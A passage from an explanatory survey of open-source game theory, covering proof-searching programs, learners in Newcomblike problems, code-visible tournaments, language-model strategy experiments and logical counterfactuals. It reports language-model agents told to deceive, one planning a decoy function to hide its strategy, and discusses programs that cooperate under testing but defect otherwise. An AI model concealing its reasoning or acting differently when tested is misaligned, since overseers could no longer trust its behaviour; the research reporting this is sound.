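Programs that simulate each other can run forever. One solution is for each program to draw a random number of steps, T, before it runs anything. If T is 0, the program acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, controlling the random numbers they receive so that they draw smaller values of T. The simulations must therefore end, and the result resembles a repeated game in which a program on step T can see what everyone did on earlier steps.

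If the programs share a source of random numbers, this method can reach any payoffs that the folk theorem allows, as long as each player gets strictly more than her minimax payoff. If each program has its own random numbers, some of those payoffs are out of reach. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 pieces of gold:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If some defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing.
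- If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.

Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects for three quarters of random sequences. He writes it so that when another program simulates it several times, every simulation gives the same result. Each of the other programs detects the defection with probability 3/4 at most, and they do so independently of each other. If they respond by hiring a lawyer, both do so with probability 9/16, and one lawyer alone cannot stop pirate 1. His average is

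9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × (3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 10) = 10.75

which is more than the 10 he would get by cooperating. If the others punish him by defecting instead, he averages about 10.66. With shared random numbers, the other two could detect his defection on the same occasions and hire their lawyers together.

Cooper and colleagues prove that no other way of simulating solves the pirates' problem without shared random numbers. Their theorem covers programs that use their opponents' code only by running it, and that still halt if one player switches to another program that reliably halts. Each such program is in effect on some random step and can detect only what happens on earlier steps. Suppose pirate 1 defects from some step onwards and has at least a 3/4 chance of being that far along. To deter him, pirate 2 must have at least a 3/4 chance of being at least one step further along. But pirate 2 could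 then defect on those steps, so pirate 1 would need at least a 3/4 chance of being further along still. The required step keeps rising, but a pirate's random step can't have a 3/4 chance of exceeding every limit.

Programs that compare their code can keep the pirates cooperating, because a payoff of 10 is more than any pirate's minimax payoff. Simulation also works without shared random numbers in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff whatever the others do. Exactly which outcomes simulation can support in other games is still an open question.

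### Swapping cooperation and defection

FairBot with a budget is also called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other, because a proof that they defect would make them defect. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell asked in 2022 what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, and left the question open.

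In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues answered the question for a particular proof system, S. S adds two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

Exchanging the two action symbols throughout any proof in S gives a proof of the exchanged statement, and it has the same length. This works because the axioms of arithmetic do not contain the symbols, the extra axiom holds either way round, and every logical step remains valid. However, statements in S refer to programs by code numbers, which the exchange would leave unchanged, so Duclaux and colleagues gave each program a name that contains the action symbols.

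Exchanging C and D throughout the code of DupocBot, including the statement it tries to prove, produces CupodBot. The outcome then follows in four steps:

1. Let a be DupocBot's action against CupodBot, and b be CupodBot's action against DupocBot.
2. Exchange C and D in both programs. Every search succeeds or fails as before, so both actions are reversed: CupodBot now plays the opposite of a, and DupocBot plays the opposite of b.
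3. This is still a match between DupocBot and CupodBot, in which CupodBot plays b. So b is the opposite of a.
4. One program therefore cooperates and the other defects. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it must be the one that defects.

The outcome is (D, C) for every budget k. With the payoffs above, DupocBot gets 4 and CupodBot gets 0. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Both statements are true, but both searches fail because S has no proof of either within k symbols.

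Duclaux and colleagues also corrected an example from the 2022 paper, in which Critch, Dennis and Russell had stated that a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Any proof that DIMCID defects also proves this conditional, because it shows that the premise is false. Such a proof would therefore make DIMCID defect, so by Löb's theorem it defects against every opponent once its budget is large enough. It acts on a spurious proof, much like the agent that takes the $5 bill in the five-and-ten problem.

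### Machine-checked proofs and an open question

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Their code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code in about two months. Because the computer checks the proofs, a reader can concentrate on ten basic definitions to understand what the results mean. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a smaller Lean library with nine programs. The library has 45 theorems about how pairs of those programs play, and an automated system reproved 40 of them.

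Some outcomes depend on an unsolved problem about how long it takes to prove that a search fails. The proof may not fit within the search's own budget. For example, a program might search for a proof in S, of at most k symbols, that it defects against itself, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and S would have proved something false, so no such proof exists and the program defects. If the consequences of every failed search could be proved within the same budget, there would be a proof of at most k symbols that this program defects, which is a contradiction.

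Nobody knows how much longer such proofs must be. It depends on how many symbols S needs to prove that it contains no contradiction of a given length. This matters for PrudentBot, whose second test often requires a proof that the opponent's search fails. If both tests have the same budget, nobody knows whether PrudentBot cooperates with itself. It cooperates with itself and DupocBot if the necessary proofs are short enough, and defects against both if they are not. Barasz and colleagues had expected their theorems to hold for bounded programs with suitable parameters, which here might mean a larger budget for the second test.

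### Deviations that the opponent cannot see

Duclaux and colleagues also consider players whose programs cannot read the opponent's full code. Each program instead receives a signal that gives a probability for each program the opponent might be. They say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program she starts with, any signal it receives and any action she wants to take, she can switch to a program that takes that action and looks the same to her opponent.

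If both players have undetectable deviations and neither chooses a program at random, reading signals about each other doesn't change the equilibrium outcomes. They are exactly those of the original game when players don't randomize their actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

To prove this, suppose two programs cooperate with each other in equilibrium. Player 1 can replace hers with a program that defects but produces the same signal. The opponent's program receives the same input as before, so it still cooperates, and player 1 gets 4 instead of 3. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium.

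For example, if the opponent can only test a program on sample inputs, a player can submit one that cooperates in every test and defects on any other input. Testing deters her from defecting only if her program cannot distinguish the real game from a test. The theorem covers only the case where both players can always hide a deviation, so it does not establish how much information is enough for cooperation.

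### Which program to submit

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when the programs can read each other's code in full. A player who expects to face DefectBot can earn at most 1, and she can earn that by submitting DefectBot herself. Duclaux and colleagues calculated all the equilibria for a set of eight programs, with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. In one group of equilibria, the players always cooperate; in a second, both cooperate with probability 11/18 and each earns 1.5 on average; and in the third, they always defect.

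In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. The eight programs include other cooperative ones, such as CooperateBot and a version of tit-for-tat, but each of these has an opponent among the eight that exploits it. Against DupocBot, none of the eight earns more than DupocBot itself does.

The folk theorem shows that many more equilibria exist, and the players may disagree about which is best. Player 2 would prefer the agreement that pays her 3.5 and player 1 only 1.5, and player 1 would prefer the reverse. If each submits the program for the agreement that favours her, neither program finds the text it checks for, and both players get 1. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that FairBot and PrudentBot offer no way to settle such conflicts. In games with several good outcomes, the natural counterparts of these programs only turn the original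 game into a coordination or bargaining game. The problem is harder when three players must agree by majority on how to divide a prize, because different coalitions can form.

The best program to submit also depends on what others are likely to submit. Against FairBot, a player earns 3 with CooperateBot, FairBot or PrudentBot. If many people submit CooperateBot, PrudentBot does better than FairBot, but if enough people submit TrollBot, CooperateBot can do better than either.

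## What have programs done when run against predictors and one another?

The programs in the last few sections mostly searched for proofs or maximised over every possible policy. Researchers and hobbyists have also tested less idealised programs, including learning algorithms, tournament entries and code written by language models.

### Learning to take both boxes

A value-based reinforcement learner estimates the reward that each action brings. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries the others. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) asked what such a learner does when rewards depend on its policy as well as its actions. In one of their examples, a self-driving car drives cautiously on randomly chosen days. Other drivers treat it the same every day, so the experiment suggests that caution adds little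 to journey times. Once other drivers know that a whole fleet drives cautiously, they cut its cars off, and journeys take much longer.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor reads the learner's probability p of taking one box. The opaque box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty, and the other box always contains 5. Taking one box therefore earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. The policy as a whole earns

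p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

which is highest at p = 1, where the learner earns 10. But for any fixed p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. The learner's estimates reflect this difference, so it takes both boxes more and more often. As p falls to 0, its reward falls to 5.

This example illustrates the earlier general result that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one in which every action is best given the policy itself. Bell and colleagues assume that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually takes only the actions with the highest estimates. If it settled on a policy that included an inferior action, it would eventually estimate that action's value correctly and stop taking it. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy in this environment, so the learner cannot settle on the best policy.

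The result depends on the learner continuing to explore. A one-boxer that stops trying both boxes may never learn that taking both would earn more. For learners that may stop exploring, Bell and colleagues proved only that the actions in the final policy must be equally good. A policy of always one-boxing meets this condition because it contains only one action.

The choice an algorithm learns in Newcomb's problem also depends on whether the predictor responds to the learner's general tendency or to each choice. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, reported that unmodified learning algorithms reach the "maximum expected utility solution", but that solution differs between the two kinds of predictor. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of the problem, the predictor foresees each choice with fixed accuracy.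 If that accuracy is 90%, one-boxing earns far more on average, so a learner would learn to take one box. The same algorithm thus follows evidential decision theory (EDT) with this predictor and causal decision theory (CDT) with one that responds to its general tendency.

Changing what the learner evaluates can also change the result. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners estimated the value of whole policies and converged on the one with the highest evidential expected utility. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* treats Bell and colleagues' theorem as a reason to evaluate policies directly. Decision theorists still dispute whether a rational choice must be ratifiable, and these results don't settle the question.

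### Learners that never settle

Some learners never reach a stable policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveller must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he expects to find her. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death's choice depends on her probability of going to each city, and she gets 10 for avoiding him and 0 for meeting him. Her best policy is to toss a fair coin, which earns 5 on average and is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that usually takes its highest-rated action and occasionally explores never gives the two cities equal probability, so it cannot settle on a policy.

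Softmax learners can do better. They choose each action with a probability that rises with its estimated value, and they gradually become more decisive. Bell and colleagues ran at least 20,000 simulations at each of many settings, using a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 and the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The learners reliably found this policy if they became decisive slowly enough.

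Bell and colleagues also tried a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −10. The opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the learner. In the runs they plotted, learners of both types kept drifting from one move to another. They suspect that neither type ever settles in this game, but they have not proved it.

### Tournaments with visible source code

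In 2013, members of LessWrong entered 21 programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. Each program could read and run its opponent's code, and each pair played one round. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry that cooperated only if its opponent would cooperate with a program that always cooperates.

Mennen (2013), in *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*, reported that the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. A reader then ran the whole tournament another 100 times:

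| Entry | What it did | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Defected at random, half the time | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defected at random, half the time | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Always defected in practice | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Cooperated only with unconditional cooperators | 33 | 37.08 |
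| CooperateBot | Always cooperated | 24 | 26.12 |

Much of the random programs' success was luck. Even in the original run, three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. In the reruns, the top two programs defected against nearly every opponent.

Defection did well because many entries cooperated with programs that defected. A commenter checked the programs that had cooperated with selbram's entry and found that all but two would always have cooperated with a plain defector. selbram had designed the entry to copy opponents that passed a test of how they handled their own source code, not to be a defector. selbram had expected many more programs like it and more mutual cooperation.

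Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting. Opponents that simulated it could run out of time and score 0 instead of 1. The delay did not raise Quinn's own score, but it lowered rivals' scores in a contest that rewarded rank.

Commenters thought people who wrote elaborate programs had focused on outwitting one another and neglected simple opponents. One participant added that some programs failed to exploit simple opponents as a side effect of trying to trick complex ones. Programs never played against copies of themselves, so CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies, would have scored the same as a program that always defects.

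A second tournament, in 2014, had eleven entries, and each pair played repeatedly. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes it as a response to the first, with a built-in, protected way to simulate opponents. Repeated play also let programs respond to an opponent's past moves without examining its code. One entry, AnderBot, used no simulation and instead cooperated on the first turn, then played much like tit-for-tat for the next ten.

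### Language models as programmers

Language models can now write the programs and revise them after seeing how an opponent plays. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether such models understand strategic code. Twelve models read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model was right 84.2% of the time even after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

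Two copies of another model, Kimi K2, then played against each other. In each of ten stages, each copy wrote a strategy in prose and turned it into a Python program, and the two programs played a ten-round game. The programs could read each other's current code. Before writing the next version, each copy saw its opponent's previous program and the record of play. The researchers ran every pairing ten times, with three sets of instructions:

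- Payoff-maximising agents tried only to get the highest score.
- Cooperative agents also tried to get a high score, but by cooperating wherever possible and without deceiving the opponent.
- Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent whenever it helped them.

Deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and all three types of agent generally earned most against cooperative opponents. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the later stages, the agents still adapted to each other, but they did so by rewriting their code between games. Another language model classified only 9.9% of the strategies from those stages as developed without reference to the opponent's previous program.

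In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and many ended up as versions of tit-for-tat. The programs became more complex in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid collecting coins and lose points when the other takes a coin of their colour. One deceptive agent worked out its opponent's rule for choosing moves, simulated the next move and picked the best reply. Its written plan included a decoy function to hide this, but the final program doesn't have one.

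Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which a type becomes more common when it earns more than the population average. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising agents took over the population from every starting mixture. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative and deceptive agents each formed a stable population. They call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but they compared only three sets of instructions, not every program a player could submit.

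In a separate experiment, two copies of DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that were meant to cooperate with similar code. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. When both had cooperated in the previous round, they did so again in 305 of 306 cases. However, the instructions also recommended starting cooperatively and suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback, and two programs that followed only this advice would cooperate throughout. The result is therefore weak evidence that comparing code caused the cooperation.

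### Strategies written in English

Glass replaces programs with strategies written as short documents in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, has a sum of money and can either split it equally with the other player, the recipient, or keep it all. The dictator's strategy can depend on the text of the recipient's strategy. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and determines which choice the dictator's strategy implies. Each strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself.

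Utility is the logarithm of one plus the money received, so each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. With $60 at stake, sharing costs the dictator about 0.68 and gives the recipient about 3.43. One share received therefore makes up for about five shares given. The model's decisions and this endowment imply the following scores:

| Strategy | Rule | Shares given | Shares received | Score |
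|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those who would share with you | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who support defectors | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat an unconditional cooperator | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | Share with those who reciprocate | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | Share with those who seem cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
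| Universalizability | Share if copies of the recipient would cooperate with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | Share with those whose decisions depend on the recipient | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
| Generous | Always share | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

Mirror shared with every strategy except Selfish, while Cooperation coalition shared with only three. The two finished almost level because Cooperation coalition gained little each time it withheld a share. Generous received fewer shares than any strategy except Selfish, because four of the other eight took everything from it.

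Glass concludes that conditional cooperation succeeds over a wide range of payoffs. Its success also depends on the choice of opponents. Seven of the nine strategies are conditional, and Selfish can exploit only Generous. If almost all the opponents were Generous, Selfish would score higher than Generous.

The language model also influences the outcome. When Mirror meets itself, its rule is consistent with either sharing or taking, and the model's output was that both copies would share. A similar ambiguity arises between two FairBots, each of which cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, but there Löb's theorem resolves it in favour of cooperation. Glass acknowledges that a language model will sometimes misread a cooperative strategy, but presents its ability to recognise the same strategy in different words as an advantage.

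As in a program game, even a follower of CDT would have good reason to write a conditional strategy, because others respond to the strategy's text.

### Similarity scores

An experiment comes closer to the twin Prisoner's Dilemma when a player is told how similar its opponent is, because the player's choice then has no effect on the opponent's. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a figure between 0% and 100% for their similarity to the other player, then asked each model to choose a move in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They collected ten answers from each model at each level of similarity.

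With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, and each began cooperating every time at some point between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its answers at 80% similarity but in none at 100%. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level, and cooperated only slightly more as similarity rose.

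The models' written reasoning included arguments from both sides of the Newcomb debate. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker and so defected even at 100%. Others took the score x as the probability that both players would make the same move. With the previous section's payoffs, cooperating is then worth 3x. The value of defecting depends on what the other player does when the moves would differ:

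- If the other player then defects regardless, defecting is worth 1, and cooperating is better when x exceeds 1/3.
- If the other player then makes the opposite move, defecting is worth x + 4(1 − x) = 4 − 3x, and cooperating is better when x exceeds 2/3.

Models that did this calculation usually made the first assumption. Kundu and colleagues developed a related equilibrium concept, in which everyone uses the same strategy and no player would gain by switching if every other player made the same switch with probability b. This is a Nash equilibrium when b is 0, and when b is 1 the shared strategy must be the best one for everyone to use.

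The models mostly gave their own payoff as the reason for cooperating and rarely mentioned the total payoff. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated in some runs even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. In other tests, Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. Some models also cooperated much less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. A model may therefore be reacting partly to the suggestion that it is dealing with something like itself, even without evidence that their choices will match.

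### Evolution in an eight-program library

Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics to study the eight programs whose equilibria the previous section described. These programs include DupocBot (the version of FairBot with a limited proof budget) and three programs from the 2013 tournament. The researchers proved what each pair of programs would do with large enough budgets, then used the results as a payoff table for the simulations. They did not run the proof searches, which would take far too long.

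One thousand populations started with random mixtures of the eight programs. All of them ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection is also an equilibrium. DupocBot survived in every population, with a final share between 15% and 100%. In 955 populations, it survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, which cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot.

The researchers then limited the information programs had about each other. Instead of its opponent's code, each program received a probability for every program in the library, with more weight on those closest to the actual opponent. They measured closeness in two ways, by how differently two programs behaved and by how many edits would turn one program's code into the other's. Transparency is the average fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. Each program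 also had a caution level, the total probability it must assign to opponents it would cooperate with before it cooperates.

For each caution level, the table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium:

| Caution | Closeness based on behaviour | Closeness based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
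| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With a caution level of 0.8 and closeness based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. Below the thresholds, populations almost always ended in mutual defection. In a few narrow ranges they never settled, and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

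### How much the library matters

With full transparency, removing one program or adding a few changed the results only slightly:

| Library | Populations reaching full cooperation |
|---|---|
| Seven programs, without CupodBot | 100% |
| The original eight | 100% |
| Ten, with two "troll" programs added | 97.5% |
| Twelve, with two more proof-searching programs | 100% |

One of the trolls cooperates with every program except DupocBot. DefectBot earns 3 against this troll, while DupocBot earns 0. If DupocBot becomes rare in a population of mostly defectors, it gains only when it meets a copy of itself. It therefore spreads so slowly that some populations were still defecting when the simulation ended.

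The results also depend on the unsolved question about proof length from the previous section. The researchers assumed that DupocBot cannot find certain proofs that two of its opponents will cooperate. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation with the original eight programs. With limited transparency, the single threshold disappeared at the higher caution levels, so full cooperation could become an equilibrium, stop being one and later become one again as transparency increased.

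All four libraries include DupocBot. Without it or a program that plays the same role, full cooperation among the programs in the payoff table would not be stable, even if every program could read its opponent's code. Among the other seven programs, the only populations that always cooperate are mixtures of CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, or copies of EBot. The cooperators in these populations earn 2, and in each population some other program would earn more. DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot, and TitForTatBot earns 3 against EBot. OBot, which cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot, earns 3 against TitForTatBot and 2 against CooperateBot.

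## What would have happened if the program had given a different answer?

Tournaments and payoff tables compare different programs, but an agent making a choice needs to compare its own options. If the agent is a deterministic program, its code allows only one of them. In Newcomb's problem, for example, `agent()` might return 1 to take one box. Asking what it would have earned by taking both boxes means supposing that the same code, run on the same input, returned 2.

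Supposing that the program outputs 2 contradicts arithmetic. Anyone who works through the code can prove that it outputs 1, so if it also outputs 2, then 1 = 2. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying both sides by any number n gives 0 = n. It is then possible to prove that taking both boxes pays a thousand dollars, that it pays a billion dollars and that it pays nothing. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, which logicians call the principle of explosion.

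Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a counterpossible. A logical counterfactual is a counterpossible about the output of a computation. Some counterpossibles seem more reasonable than others, despite explosion, the principle that anything follows from a contradiction. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses the example of P = NP, roughly the claim that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly. If P equalled NP, the cryptography that protects the Internet would fail. That conditional would still seem right even if someone proved that P does not equal NP, although formally the opposite conclusion would follow just as well.

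Deterministic physics raises a similar puzzle. The laws of nature and the initial state of the universe together determine what you choose. Yet it seems that if you had chosen differently, no law would have been broken and the initial state would have been the same. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* discusses a 2023 proposal for keeping both intuitions, but finds it unconvincing. The puzzle is harder for programs. Although we can imagine a universe with different laws or a different beginning, the same code, correctly run on the same input, gives the same output in every universe.

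### Intervening on a function

Functional decision theory (FDT) needs logical counterfactuals, because an agent following it asks what would happen if its decision function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. The systems need no common cause. If humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe each built a calculator, the two machines would still give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048.

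Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her notes also depend on the function the calculator computes. Correlation alone is not enough. If the scribe's calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink had she bought a green one. FDT treats Newcomb's predictor like a second calculator computing the same function, and the smoking lesion like the colour of the Tokyo calculator. It therefore recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

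The rule for choosing an action is

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, x is what it has observed, V is its utility, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The operator "do" denotes an intervention. Causal decision theory (CDT) intervenes on the agent's physical act, while FDT intervenes on the output of the rule. The rule appears on both sides of the equation, but this is not a problem, because an agent can have a variable for its output without knowing the value.

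If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the opaque box has a 99% chance of being full when the output is set to "one box" and a 1% chance when it is set to "two boxes", so FDT favours one box. This result depends on an arrow in G from the agent's decision function to the prediction. Without that arrow, the probability of a full box would be the same in both calculations, and taking both boxes would give an expected $1,000 more.

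Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how to draw the arrows in the graph G. They would have liked an operator that takes any logical sentence and returns what the world would be like if it were true, but they did not know how to define one, so they made G an input to the rule. Judea Pearl has explained how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Schwarz criticises them for asking us to suppose that a function has an output it does not have without explaining how to calculate probabilities under that supposition.

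Defenders of such counterfactuals reply that the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. But they don't yet know which, so the comparison works better for an agent that is still deciding than for one that already knows its output.

An agent cannot assume that one thing depends on another just because the two must match. Pruss (2026), in *Action-guiding counterfactuals*, imagines Alice, who by nature cannot lie and knows everything about human affairs. It seems to follow that if she said there was no poverty, there would be no poverty. She would like there to be none, so she says there is none. Pruss calls this absurd. Alice's words match the facts as reliably as a perfect prediction matches an act, but they match because her words depend on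 the facts. An agent that held every necessary connection fixed while varying its own output would make the same mistake.

### A graph and a proof search

Soares and Fallenstein made two attempts to fill this gap. The first used a graph with a node for each algorithm. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, one node represents the algorithm both players run, with an arrow to each player's action. To evaluate cooperation, the agent sets that node to "cooperate" and follows the arrows. Both players then cooperate and get 2 each. If the agent sets the node to "defect", both defect and get 1 each.

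To draw a logical graph, someone has to find the algorithm in the physical world. Even a causal graph requires some of this work, because a detailed description of a computer lists transistors and has no part labelled "the agent's action". The logical graph must also show everywhere else the same algorithm runs, even if the code is in another language or someone has deliberately disguised it.

No program can decide in every case whether two players behave alike. For any program M, suppose one player runs M to the end and then cooperates, while another cooperates immediately. They behave alike exactly when M halts, so a perfect test for equivalent players would also solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

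Many opponents are not exact copies either. One might do what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph then needs arrows to the opponent's action from both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness. Even if every algorithm had a node, it would be unclear how far a change should spread. The change should obviously affect a program that calls the agent, but Soares and Fallenstein could not say what should happen to a program that merely correlates with the agent without referring to it, or to a person who acts on a rough idea of what the agent will do.

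The second attempt was the proof search described earlier, which needs no graph because a proof about the environment's code covers every place the agent appears in it. The search works when the program running it is also the agent being evaluated, because the agent then cannot prove that it will avoid one of its options. The search can fail when a program uses it to evaluate a different program.

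Suppose that the actions High, Med and Low lead to payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and that a program always outputs Low. The search looks for a way to get 3 and tries Med before High. Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves that the program never outputs Med, so it also proves "if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3". The search therefore returns Med as the program's best action. If it had tried High first, it would have returned the right answer, but the proof could still have relied only on the fact that the program never outputs High.

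Replacing proofs with probabilities does not help, because the probability that this program outputs Med is zero. Soares and Fallenstein ended up unsure whether any satisfactory general method exists.

### Three ways to change the answer

A contradiction arises only if we change the program's output while keeping everything that determines it, so we can avoid one by saying exactly what to change. Thomas Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* defines an intervention on a program as holding some of its variables fixed while it runs. Before each instruction, the altered program checks whether the instruction would write to one of those variables and, if so, leaves the value unchanged.

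In Icard's example, Alf is in trouble and has two neighbours, Bea and Cam. Each checks whether the other is already on the way to help and, if not, gets ready and goes without checking again. If we set "Alf is in trouble" to true, both go. If we also set "Bea is going" to true from the start, Cam sees her and stays at home. The usual causal models, which consist of equations, cannot give both results. In those models, if Alf's trouble makes both neighbours go, then also supposing that Bea goes cannot change what Cam does. A program can give both results because its outcome can depend on when a change takes effect.

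The same is true in a version of Newcomb's problem with two predictors and two opaque boxes:

```
def world():
    red  = 500_000 if agent()  == 1 else 0
    blue = 500_000 if agent2() == 1 else 0
    action = agent()
    return red + blue + (1_000 if action == 2 else 0)
```

An action of 1 means leaving the extra $1,000, and 2 means taking it. The predictor who fills the red box runs the file that contains the agent's code. The predictor who fills the blue box runs `agent2`, which someone else wrote independently and which always gives the same answer as the agent. The agent in fact returns 1 and earns $1,000,000. Here are three ways to suppose that it had returned 2:

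| What we change | Red box | Blue box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of `action` during the run | full | full | $1,001,000 |
| The code in the agent's file | empty | full | $501,000 |
| The function's output wherever anything computes it | empty | empty | $1,000 |

Holding `action` at 2 does not affect either predictor, since both still run the original code. CDT uses this comparison. Editing the file changes what the red box's predictor runs, but `agent2` is in a different file and still returns 1. FDT uses the last row, which is the only one that involves something impossible, because the code of `agent2` is unchanged but its output is different.

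Icard's definition gives an exact answer once someone has written the program and chosen which variables to hold fixed, but it does not show that `agent` and `agent2` compute the same function. In his framework, one variable directly influences another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, can change the second. A computer searching for such a change will eventually find one if it exists, but no algorithm can always establish that there is none.

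Chance complicates the question further. Icard shows how to apply one of Pearl's procedures to programs. One updates the model on what actually happened, makes the change, then runs the model forward. Suppose an agent faces the fallible predictor from earlier, who occasionally reverses a correct prediction. The agent takes one box and finds it empty, so the predictor must have reversed the prediction. If we change the function's output to "two boxes" and keep the reversal, the predictor works out "two boxes", reverses it to "one box" and fills the opaque box, so the agent would have got $1,001,000.

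On this model, an unlucky one-boxer would have been better off taking both boxes. This doesn't give the agent a reason to take both boxes, because when choosing it doesn't yet know whether the reversal has happened and has to average over both possibilities. Even if everyone agrees to change the function's output everywhere, the choice that would have paid more on a particular occasion can differ from the one the agent should have made.

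### Uncertainty instead of impossible worlds

Jessica Taylor, who helped introduce reflective oracles, argued that decision theory can do without logical counterfactuals. She imagines a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A outputs X, yet it remembers that it could have taken action Y. A logical counterfactual would explain this memory by positing a world in which A outputs Y, but Taylor offered two alternatives.

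Suppose a robot did X. According to counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if it had done Y. Before acting, the robot was uncertain what it would do, so it could work out what must follow from each action and choose the one with the best guaranteed result. Proof-searching agents choose in much the same way. Once the robot knows that it did X, every statement of the form "if I did Y, then …" is trivially true and no longer useful.

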